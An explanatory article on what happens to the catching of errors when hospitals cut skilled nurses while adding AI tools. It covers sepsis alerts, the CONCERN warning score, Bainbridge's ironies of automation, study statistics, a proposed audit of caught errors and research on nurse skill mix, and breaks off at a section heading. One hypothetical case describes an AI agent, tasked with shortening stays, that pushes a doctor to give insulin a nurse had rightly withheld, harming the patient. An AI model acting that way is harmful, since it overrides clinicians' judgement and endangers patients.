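# Replacing skilled hospital staff when AI assists: what happens to the catching of errors

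## Why the staff who are replaced matter to the safety of the system

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will deteriorate, read heart tracings and scans, draft notes and suggest treatment. Most of these tools raise an alert or make a recommendation, which a member of staff then accepts, corrects or ignores. Safety therefore depends on both the tool's accuracy and the person's ability to notice when it is wrong. Some hospitals that introduce AI, or start using nurses who work by video from another building, also cut skilled bedside posts or fill them with people who have had shorter training. This may remove the people who were catching errors made by the AI and by their colleagues.

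### From alert to action

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, an algorithm used in two San Diego emergency departments to scan electronic records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The alert goes to the patient's nurse, who picks from set replies such as "no infection suspected", "treatment in progress" or "will notify a doctor immediately". Nurses passed about 55% of alerts to a doctor and closed 5.9% without an answer. For most of the rest, the nurse judged that no immediate call was needed. The hospital chose nurses to screen the alerts because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and may not have the right chart open.

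Nurses can filter out wrong alerts only if they have grounds for doubting them. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse with 14 years' experience, describes an elderly woman who arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse, who ran the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

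This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case, but it shows what catching an error involves. Hart noticed something at the bedside, knew what it meant for the treatment, and stood his ground against the person running the shift. He did not recalculate the algorithm's score, and the alert may even have been right about the sepsis; the danger was the standard treatment attached to it. A hospital cannot assume that anyone it puts in front of the screen will do the same as Hart. Hospitals also often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool errs, according to *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute.

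### Replacement and addition

Replacement means taking skilled staff away and covering their work with technology, less-trained staff or both. Addition means bringing in technology or remote experts while keeping the existing bedside staff. The same product can serve either purpose, depending on how the hospital staffs the ward. *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients* (Muir, Maye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 880 bedside nurses in 418 American hospitals that used virtual nurses, who watch patients, handle admissions or teach by video. A nurse on a medical-surgical ward described replacement, reporting that management was trying to "count them in the floor staffing ratio", which affected how many people the ward could have on the floor. A nurse on an intermediate care unit described addition, with virtual nurses serving as an extra set of eyes and catching bedside errors in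 the rate of intravenous infusions.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a tool that turns the pattern of nurses' charting into a risk score. Nurses who worry about a patient check and document more, often before the vital signs change, and CONCERN shows that worry to the whole team as a green, yellow or red icon. Fewer patients died on the units that had the score. The trial added the score to ordinary nursing and left the policies for calling help as they were, so it does not show that AI can watch patients in place of nurses. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti said that the system would not work without the nurses' decisions and expert opinions. A hospital that cited CONCERN to justify employing fewer registered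 nurses (RNs, nurses with full professional training and a licence) would weaken the source of information the tool depends on.

### Bainbridge's argument

The theory behind the worry is older than hospital AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants such as power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that a plant's designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

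Automation makes it harder for an operator to take over. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades, because people quickly recall only what they use often. They build this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

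Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The designers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision and can judge only whether it looks acceptable.

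Bainbridge also saw that the damage could be delayed by a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant are its former manual operators, who still have their old skills, but their successors never had the chance to learn them. In medicine, deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice, and never-skilling means failing to acquire it because the machine did the work from which a newcomer would have learned. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable system may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives its operators the least practice. A hospital that budgets for a cheaper workforce because its tool is reliable does the opposite.

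Bainbridge reasoned from control rooms and counted no clinical errors, so her argument may apply only partly to a ward. The San Diego nurses received an average of 1.65 sepsis alerts each per month and spent the rest of their time with patients, so the tool took little practice away from them. Someone whose whole job becomes watching screens is much closer to the operator she described. In her "impossible task", the supervisor also has the same information as the machine and handles it more slowly, whereas Hart was looking at the patient. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. The human check is probably most valuable where staff have independent access to the patient, and moving them from the ward to a video desk removes part of that access.

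*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument from automation to procedures and training. Engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a fault to control, even though their solutions depend on that variation. Under the protocol, for example, Hart's refusal counted as a deviation.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that a computer whose decisions a person must check should reach them by methods, and at a pace, that the person can follow. Each of these remedies costs money or slows the work, and a proposal to replace staff ought to account for that.

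### Four claims to test

The worry about replacement combines four claims, any of which could turn out false on its own:

1. Hospitals that bring in AI go on to employ fewer skilled staff, or staff with less training.
2. Those staff catch fewer errors.
3. The experts who remain lose skill, and newcomers do not acquire it.
4. The figures that hospitals routinely collect do not show the loss.

Two cases bear on the claim about employment, though they cannot show how common it is for hospitals to replace staff with AI. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an Ohio hospital that is phasing out dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch heart rhythms, for technology that the hospital says will bring information closer to the bedside. In New York, the nurses' union blames AI for the loss of twelve jobs at Montefiore Medical Center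 (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*), which the hospital denies (Truthdig, *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*).

Most of the dispute is about whether less-trained staff catch fewer errors. If they catch as many, replacement saves money without making care less safe. If they catch fewer, patients may still be safer overall, provided the tool prevents more errors than the departed staff would have caught. Loss of skill takes years, so a six-month pilot will probably not detect it. Caught errors may not appear in the routine figures, and a missed error can look like the natural course of an illness. Antonia Villarruel, dean of nursing at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Penn Today's *AI in nursing raises questions about safety, ethics, and human care* that many organisations eager to adopt AI may lack clear standards for validating it and monitoring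 it in use.

### The case for replacement

Managers who propose replacing nurses often cite a shortage. WHO put the global shortfall at 5.8 million nurses in 2023 and expects it to fall to 4.1 million by 2030. In the United States, the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis (2025) projects that the supply of registered nurses (RNs) will meet 92% of demand in 2028. For a ward that cannot recruit, the alternative to a virtual nurse may be an empty bed. Trinity Health, a chain of 93 hospitals, reopened closed beds and units after it formed teams of an RN on the ward, an experienced RN on video and a nursing aide, its chief nurse says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Virtual nursing could upend traditional staff ratios*. But the same American projection has supply meeting only 83% of demand for licensed practical nurses, who have a shorter training and are the usual substitutes, so they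 will be scarcer than the RNs they would replace. Wells and Park call the nurse shortage a myth.

Hospitals also have to consider cost. According to Catholic Health World, Trinity's time studies indicated that a practical nurse could do about 40% of a registered nurse's bedside work, and that a nursing assistant could support 20–25% of it. These shares are large, but time studies record tasks, and nurses usually notice problems while doing something else. A nurse washing a patient, for example, also sees the patient's skin and hears their breathing. The head of the laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York told Scientific American that an AI agent that telephones patients before a heart procedure saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. That is about nine hours a week, and a nurse at the hospital testified that nurses must still check the agent's work.

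Defenders of existing staffing tend to pass over human error. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with the 167 certified technicians who had originally analysed heart recordings from 14,606 patients, averaging 14 days each. Panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the findings. The technicians missed critical rhythm disturbances in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 3.2 for the AI, though the AI raised more false alarms (12 per 1,000 patient-days against 5). The technicians' risk of a miss was about 8 times the AI's in recordings of one or two days and about 18 times in those of eight days or more, which is roughly what one would expect from Bainbridge's point about vigilance.

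Employees of the AI's maker helped write the study, and the recordings came from outpatients, so the result does not apply directly to a technician who must call a nurse within a minute. A doctor would also still review the episodes the AI selected. Even so, such a large gap is hard to dismiss. The case for replacement is strongest in work like this, where nearly everything the person needs is in a signal the machine also receives, and it is weaker at the bedside. UC Davis Health piloted a chest sensor that tracked vital signs on a cancer unit and dropped it after about a year. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that nurses were catching the decline much faster in the sickest patients. The hospital said it dropped the sensor because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

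### How to read the numbers

One standard measure in studies of staffing and AI is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 20 of 100 patients die on one ward, the odds of death are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 die on another, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. The odds ratio is 0.44, but the risk ratio (10% divided by 20%) is 0.5, so a reader who mistakes the first for the second will overestimate the effect. The two ratios are nearly equal when events are rare. In the CONCERN trial, one group had 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays and the other had 265 in 27,869, which gives an odds ratio of 0.574 and a risk ratio of 0.576.

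A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event at each moment among the patients still at risk. If 10 of every 1,000 patients still on one ward die each day, and 6 of every 1,000 on another, the hazard ratio is 0.6. The measure accounts for some patients staying longer than others. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences, Rossetti and colleagues found a hazard ratio for death of 0.644, the source of the widely repeated "35.6% lower risk". NEJM Journal Watch gave the absolute figures: 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Both the relative and absolute figures are correct, and a board should ask for both.

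A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data if chance is the only source of error. Ten deaths among 1,000 patients is a rate of 1%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 deaths among 10,000 patients, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and CONCERN's interval of 0.532 to 0.778 excluded it. An interval that includes 1 does not establish that a change was safe. If a small study of a staffing cut found a hazard ratio of 1.10 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.60, the result would be compatible with anything from 25% fewer deaths to 60% more.

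### How the study designs differ

No confidence interval corrects for an unfair comparison, and here the design of the study matters.

In a cross-sectional survey, Muir and colleagues found that 53% of nurses thought virtual nursing improved care and 57% said it did not reduce their workload. Hospitals already short of nurses may be the most likely to buy the service, and a survey done at a single point in time cannot separate the effect of the service from the effect of the shortage.

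In a before-and-after study in San Diego, 10.3% of sepsis patients died in the 705 days before COMPOSER was introduced and 9.5% in the 145 days after, a fall of 0.8 percentage points. The published reduction is 1.9 points because Boussina and colleagues used a statistical model which predicted that deaths would otherwise have risen to 11.4%, with an interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. More than half of the published benefit depends on that prediction, and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Any other change over the same period can also be mistaken for an effect of the tool, and a change in staffing is a likely candidate. The 2026 systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* raises this problem with a different sepsis system, whose evaluators found 18.7% lower mortality where staff confirmed the alert within three hours. Staff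 are more likely to reply promptly on better-staffed shifts and when patients are more obviously ill, so a prompt reply may be a sign of good staffing as much as a cause of survival.

A longitudinal study measures the same hospitals or people repeatedly. Suppose mortality rises from 2.0% to 2.4% in hospitals that cut their registered nurses, and from 2.0% to 2.1% in hospitals that keep them. The difference between these increases, 0.3 percentage points, is a better estimate of the effect of the cuts than a comparison of the final rates alone, because it removes the influence of permanent differences between the hospitals. It does not remove the influence of a financial crisis that led to the cuts and also harmed care in other ways.

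Randomisation deals with that problem. A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards at random, because staff can hardly use a tool for one patient and ignore it for the next. CONCERN had 74 units, 37 with the score and 37 without. The strength of such a trial is limited by the number of wards as well as the number of patients, and patients who move between wards make the comparison less clear.

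A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital that intends to make the change everywhere. With 12 wards, three might switch each quarter in random order until all have switched after a year, with the wards still waiting used as the comparison. The analysis must allow for trends over time, since more wards will have switched in the later months. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, planned such a trial of an electronic warning score in British hospitals, because most earlier studies were before-and-after comparisons, which other events in the same period could distort. A hospital could phase in a staffing change in the same way, and stop after the first three wards if the results were bad.

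## Finding out which errors the skilled staff catch

A nurse's job description lists tasks such as giving medicines, recording vital signs and teaching patients, but it rarely includes noticing other people's mistakes. A proposal to replace nurses that reassigns only the listed tasks can therefore leave nobody to catch those mistakes. Anyone judging such a proposal should first find out which errors the current staff catch.

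### Studies that counted catches

Researchers first studied errors with medicines. The Truth About Nursing, an advocacy group, claims that nurses are the staff most likely to stop an error. The first study it lists in support is *System analysis of adverse drug events* (1995), in which Leape, Bates and colleagues looked for the faults in hospital systems that led to drug injuries. The likelihood of catching an error depends on where it happens. In the incident reports used in *Medication-related incidents at 19 hospitals* (2020), most prescribing errors did not reach the patient, while most errors in giving the drug reached the patient but did no harm. A nurse can catch a doctor's wrong dose before giving it, but usually nobody is there to catch the nurse's own mistake at the bedside. Having less-trained staff give the drugs could therefore weaken the check on prescriptions and add errors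 that nobody else would catch.

Rothschild, Hurley and colleagues (2006), in *Recovery from medical errors*, observed nursing care in a ten-bed coronary care unit for 150 hours and gathered incident reports over 147 days. Two doctors judged whether each incident was an error and how much harm it could have done. Nurses recovered 142 errors. They stopped 69% before the errors reached the patient and caught the rest in time to prevent harm (13%) or to keep it from getting worse (18%). Observers found 86 of the errors, about one every hour and three-quarters. The other 56 came from the reports, about one every two and a half days. The observers may have picked busy hours, but that could hardly explain the whole gap between the two rates.

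Most boards rely on incident reports, so they see a small fraction of the errors that staff catch. Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, interviewed nine nurses about near misses that went unreported. Some had not thought of the event as a near miss, and some were confused about the reporting system.

Asking staff to log the errors they catch costs less than using observers. *Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors* summarises a study in which Ann Rogers and colleagues asked 502 critical care nurses to keep a daily log for 28 days. Only 184 recorded discovering an error. They listed 367 errors, including 163 involving medicines and 115 involving procedures, made by doctors, pharmacists, technicians and unit secretaries as well as nurses. In *Medical errors recovered by critical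 care nurses*, Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010) instead used an online survey that asked nurses to recall the previous year. Nearly a quarter of the errors reported were potentially lethal. The share among everyday catches is probably lower, because people remember a near-disaster better than a corrected chart.

Published rates for critical care nurses range from one error caught per week to two per eight-hour shift. *Nurses' role in medical error recovery* (Gaffney, Hatcher and Milligan, 2016) reviewed such studies and found that a strong safety culture helped nurses to recover errors. Because the published rates vary so widely, a hospital has to count the errors its own staff catch.

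In *Enhancing Patient Safety*, a survey of 184 medical-surgical nurses who had recovered an average of 22 errors each, nurses with more education and expertise recovered more. This finding bears most directly on replacement, but those nurses may also have been better at recognising an error or more willing to claim a recovery, so the survey cannot show how many catches a ward would lose by hiring people with less training. Interviews help to explain why training might matter. In *Attempting to protect self and patient* (Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani, 2023), 20 intensive care nurses and managers described sizing up the situation, identifying the error, analysing it, working out who should correct it and limiting the damage. Someone who can spot a wrong number but does not know whom to call can complete only some of these steps.

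### Failure to rescue

The outcome measure closest to catching errors is failure to rescue, the share of patients with a treatable complication who die. Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients. In the first, 100 have a complication and 10 of those die, a rate of 10%. In the second, 150 have a complication and 12 of those die, a rate of 8%. The second hospital has more deaths, but its staff save a larger share of the patients who have complications.

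The measure comes close to showing how well staff catch problems, because a complication such as bleeding or infection gives them time to notice it. *The Role of Surveillance in the Association Between the Nurse Work Environment and Patient Safety Culture* (2026) describes nursing surveillance as a repeated cycle of assessing the patient, recognising a pattern, interpreting it and escalating in time. A lapse at any step can make a treatable complication fatal. Death after surgical complications also depends more on the hospital than on the patient, according to research cited in *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain*, in its account of a Dutch camera-monitoring project. This is why researchers on nurse staffing use the measure so often.

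The failure-to-rescue rate, the share of patients with complications who die, misses errors that staff catch before they cause harm. If a nurse stops a tenfold overdose, the patient has no complication and is not counted. The rate also depends on the doctors, the supply of intensive care beds and how thoroughly the hospital records minor complications. On a single ward it is too imprecise to guide a decision. With 6 deaths among 60 patients with complications, the rate is 10% and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 20%. A board should track the rate across the whole hospital over years and count caught errors directly on the ward.

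### Missed and false sepsis alerts

Hospital AI also makes errors. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. An outside validation in 2021 found that, at the usual settings, the model flagged 33% of septic patients and 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* repeats these figures. Researchers often summarise such models by the area under the curve, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled outside studies and found 0.65.

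Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that each hospital can tune on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one in all four, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of septic patients. The table below converts the study's rates into numbers of patients.

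| Per 1,000 visits | Patients with sepsis | Flagged beforehand | Missed | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 165 |
| Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 109 |
| Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 63 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 |

For each correct flag, staff would have to dismiss roughly three to seven wrong ones, and they would have to find the missed patients without a prompt. A hospital could lower the threshold to miss fewer patients, but this would produce more false alerts. The table also leaves out the 10% to 30% of septic patients who became septic within their first hour, before a blood count was available. The model does not score these patients.

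The model does help, since its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gave the example of a patient whose heart rate creeps up over several hours, who has a borderline fever and vomits once, and whose old record shows cancer that the patient forgot to mention. Software can put these facts together faster than a busy nurse. A fair audit should therefore count what the AI catches and the staff miss, as well as the reverse.

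Catching a wrong score is also of limited use if staff cannot correct it. In a survey by the union National Nurses United, reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement.

### Invented and omitted facts in AI-written notes

Software that drafts notes makes errors that are harder to see. The American Hospital Association's *AI Advances to Reduce Burden on Nurses Get a Fresh Look* describes a pilot in which a nurse's phone records the bedside conversation, an AI tool enters details such as the pain score in the record, and the nurse reviews them before filing. The draft may include something that nobody said or observed, or omit something important. Goettl pointed out that on a children's ward the software has to work out who is the patient and who is family. If it fails, it could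 record a father's remark about his own headache as the child's symptom. The software can also miss care that a nurse gives without describing it aloud.

A reviewer who was in the room can spot the invented headache at once, but someone reading the note later, on the next shift or at a video desk, sees a plausible sentence. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. Wells and Park open their report with a fictional shift, based on the experiences of real nurses, in which a nurse uses at least eight kinds of AI and spends part of the night correcting AI-generated summaries and orders. The story shows that checking takes nursing time, but it gives no error rate, so a hospital would have to measure its own.

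Omissions can also mislead an AI that acts on the record. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a diabetic patient is due insulin with a meal, but the meal is late. The nurse gives the patient crackers and withholds the insulin, which could otherwise push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. The record shows a missed dose without a reason, so an AI agent tasked with shortening hospital stays treats the nurse's catch as a lapse and urges a junior doctor to follow the protocol. The doctor gives the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level.

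### What CONCERN depends on

CONCERN, the warning system built on nurses' charting, treats such departures from routine as information. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains that nurses write their worries into the record, where colleagues rarely read them. On a paper chart a nurse could circle a value in red, and CONCERN looks for the equivalent in electronic records. The trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), lists the model's inputs from the previous 12 hours as the frequency and timing of vital signs, comments and notes, the wording of the notes, as-needed drugs given, and scheduled drugs withheld. A breathing rate taken at three in the morning on an ordinary ward is informative because nurses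 normally let patients sleep. The designers set the score so that 2–3% of patients would show red and 20–25% yellow.

The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, ran from October 2020 to October 2022 at four hospitals in two American health systems. It excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. Patients on units with the score had a lower death rate. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports that they also had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis and a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The combination of more transfers and fewer deaths suggests that teams acted sooner.

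In the original report, hospital stays were also 11.2% shorter, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center announced a saving of more than half a day. The researchers later corrected the ratio to 0.96, or about 4% shorter, with a confidence interval of 0.93 to 0.99 (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*). A supplier's slide may still show the old figure.

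The same review shows how unusual the trial's result is. Yin and colleagues found 28 randomised trials of surveillance technology. When they pooled the comparable ones, predictive models gave an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with large benefit or large harm. They excluded CONCERN from the pooling because it included intensive care units. A hospital buying another predictive tool cannot assume that it will get CONCERN's results.

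Suppose a hospital installs CONCERN and then cuts the nurses whose behaviour it measures. A nurse with four patients who thinks one looks grey may go back twice in the night to check. With eight patients, the same nurse may not have time, so the extra readings never enter the record and the score stays green. A green score could then mean either that the patient is well or that nobody had time to look, and the screen would not show which. An assistant might take every reading on schedule and produce a complete chart without the extra readings a worried nurse would add.

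The trial did not test a staffing cut, so the size of this effect is unknown, and the signal might partly survive. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who was not one of the trial's authors, told CODEX Learning Hub (*Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*) that care assistants, relatives and doctors can also prompt the extra checks. When hospitals relaxed their charting rules during the pandemic, overloaded nurses kept recording vital signs and dropped routine paperwork, according to Rossetti's 2026 slides. But Gleason also said that staff enter readings later on hectic shifts, and that charting habits differ between units and between nurses. A hospital that changes its staffing should treat CONCERN as an untested tool and check again whether its colours predict deterioration. It should do the same if it introduces automatic charting. Rossetti, a named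 inventor on a CONCERN patent application, expects automatic charting to change nurses' documentation patterns.

### How often AI leads to staff cuts

Nobody appears to have counted how many hospitals have cut skilled staff because of AI. In the best-known case, the twelve nurses at Montefiore worked in utilization review, according to the OECD's *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026). Such nurses check whether a patient's treatment and length of stay meet insurers' criteria. They may catch errors in the record, but they do not watch patients, so the case is weaker evidence about bedside care than it first seems.

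Wells and Park wrote their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They drew on focus groups, workshops, and industry and news sources. These methods can uncover problems managers have not noticed, but cannot show how common those problems are. One of the tools they examined is Timpani, scheduling software used by the hospital chain HCA. Nurses said it assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and left one intensive care shift badly short of staff, according to a summary by the Chinese newswire Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026). In *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*, Twenter (2026) reported staffing concerns at several HCA locations. If those accounts are right, software can leave a ward short of nurses even if no jobs are cut, so a count of layoffs would miss the shortage.

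Employment figures, however, suggest that mass replacement is unlikely so far. Wells and Park themselves note, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, that health care is the leading source of job growth in the United States. Skill mix, the share of nursing hours worked by registered nurses, could still be changing, since a hospital that replaces one registered nurse with two assistants adds a job. For a particular proposal, the ward's own rosters are better evidence than any of these sources.

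### A two-week catch audit

A ward can audit which errors its skilled staff catch by using observation and logbooks together for two weeks. It should do this before the hospital decides whether to replace them.

1. Choose the wards named in the proposal and one similar ward that will not change. Cover nights and weekends, when fewer senior people are around.
2. Define a catch in one sentence: something was wrong or about to go wrong, and someone noticed and acted. Include decisions to hold back or delay a treatment.
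3. Give all staff a card or phone form that takes under a minute, and promise in writing that managers will not use the entries for discipline.
4. Place an observer on the ward for about 40 hours, spread over all shifts. At the rate Rothschild and colleagues observed, this would yield some 23 catches. Forty nurses logging at the rate in Rogers's study would add about 15 in two weeks.
5. Record what staff do with each AI alert and draft note: accept, change or reject it, and why. Afterwards, go through the records of patients who deteriorated to find the ones the AI missed and the ones the staff missed.
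6. Ask two clinicians from outside the ward to rate how serious each error could have been, without telling them who caught it.

Each entry should record the time, the role, qualifications and experience of the person who caught the error, and how many patients they were looking after. It should also record whether the error came from a colleague, a device or an AI tool, and whether it had reached the patient. The most useful line is the answer to "What made you doubt it?" The last line should record what the person did and whom they had to persuade.

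The reviewers then sort the catches by the knowledge each one needed. *Strategies used by critical care nurses*, a focus-group study, lists eight ways nurses identify errors, including knowing the patient, the plan of care, the policy and the other staff. The categories below adapt that list and add clinical judgement.

| Knowledge needed | Example | Who could still catch it after replacement |
|---|---|---|
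| The rule | A dose exceeds the written limit | An assistant with a checklist, or software |
| The plan | A new order contradicts this morning's decision | Anyone who heard the decision or can find it in the record |
| The patient | A man who was joking yesterday is muddled today | Someone who has looked after him before |
| The colleagues | A locum does not know how the ward handles a certain drug | Someone who has worked there for some time |
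| The clinical meaning | Standard fluids would harm a patient on dialysis | An experienced nurse or doctor |

Reviewers should also mark every error that was caught because someone was in the room, since a remote nurse may miss these however well trained they are. They should separately mark catches where someone had to keep objecting. The focus groups listed persevering and being physically present among the ways nurses get an error corrected, and a new assistant may find both difficult.

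If most of the serious catches needed only the rule, the proposal has a reasonable case. For those that needed more, it should name the person who will make them on a night shift after the change. Staff whose jobs are at stake have a motive to log too many catches, and managers have a motive to discount what staff log, so the observer and the outside reviewers are worth paying for.

Two weeks is too short to measure how often staff catch rare errors. If a ward's staff record catching no potentially lethal errors in 14 days, they could still be catching as many as three per fortnight on average, or about one every five days. The auditors should also ask each nurse to describe the most serious error they stopped in the past year, and sort those accounts in the same way, but not use them to estimate a rate.

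## Weighing the studies of nurse staffing and less-trained substitutes

A catch audit can show a board which errors its skilled staff stop, but not how many more patients would die without them. To estimate this, researchers have compared death rates between hospitals with more and fewer registered nurses (RNs), or between well-staffed and short-staffed days on the same ward. Most of these studies find that patients do worse when RNs are scarce. Researchers disagree about skill mix, specifically whether a ward with enough staff in total becomes more dangerous when a smaller share of them are RNs. Any proposal to replace RNs with assistants and software depends on the answer.

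### Hospitals with different skill mixes

Some American hospitals have gone back to "team nursing", in which lower-paid staff take over part of the work of registered nurses (RNs). *Alternative Models of Nurse Staffing May Be Dangerous in High-Stakes Hospital Care* (Lasater, Muir and colleagues, 2024) estimates how this might affect patients, using the 2019 records of 6,559,704 people in 2,676 hospitals. All were on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. Where the RN share was 10 percentage points lower, patients had 7% higher odds of dying in hospital and 1% higher odds of readmission, and their stays were 2% longer. The researchers expect this harm even if a hospital keeps its total nursing hours the same.

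Lasater and colleagues projected 10,947 avoidable deaths a year from a 10-point cut in registered nurses' share of the nursing staff. Spread evenly over the study's hospitals, that is about four deaths per hospital, or one for every 600 Medicare patients. That few would probably not stand out in one hospital's statistics, so a manager could truthfully report no visible change in mortality after a cut that did harm. The study also projected that hospitals would forgo nearly $3 billion a year in savings because patients would stay longer, which weakens the financial case for cheaper staff.

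Team nursing can lower the RN share by 40 to 50 percentage points. Compounding the 7% increase for each 10-point drop gives 31% to 40% higher odds of death. This assumes that each further drop raises the odds by the same proportion, which a comparison of hospitals as they were in 2019 cannot establish.

Linda Aiken and colleagues reported a larger effect in *Nursing skill mix in European hospitals* (2017), a cross-sectional study of 275,519 surgical patients with staffing figures from a survey of 13,077 nurses. The odds of death were 11% higher for each 10-point fall in the RN share. The study also reports 21% higher odds when one assistant replaces one nurse for every 25 patients, which is the same result applied to a bigger change. The hospitals averaged six carers for every 25 patients, four of them RNs, so the swap lowers the RN share by nearly 17 points, from 67% to 50%.

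The evidence doesn't clearly show that practical nurses, who have more training than assistants, are better substitutes. *The association between nurse staffing and hospital outcomes in injured patients* reports that an extra 15 minutes of practical-nurse time per patient per day was associated with 15% higher odds of death among American trauma patients. Practical nurses averaged only 12 minutes a day with each patient, so an extra 15 minutes would more than double their time. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals. Before that adjustment, the extra time was associated with 9% lower odds of death, though chance could explain that figure.

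Reviews can make this literature look more unanimous than it is. Twigg, Kutzer and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative systematic review of the association between nurse skill mix*, reviewed 63 studies and reported that a higher RN share was associated with better results on 12 outcomes, including death, failure to rescue, sepsis and pneumonia. They counted an association when at least 75% of the studies with statistically significant results pointed the same way. If three studies found fewer deaths with more RNs, one found more deaths and sixteen found no significant difference, the review would still report an association. They also gave every study equal weight, although one compared 96 patients and another covered more than two million.

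Bourgon Labelle, Audet and colleagues (2019), in *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death*, found more mixed results for surgical patients. Across 44 studies, 39 of them cross-sectional, deaths within 30 days were lower where hospitals had more nurses and where more of the registered nurses held a bachelor's degree. But the four studies that compared skill mix with in-hospital deaths found no significant link.

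### The doctors behind the nurses

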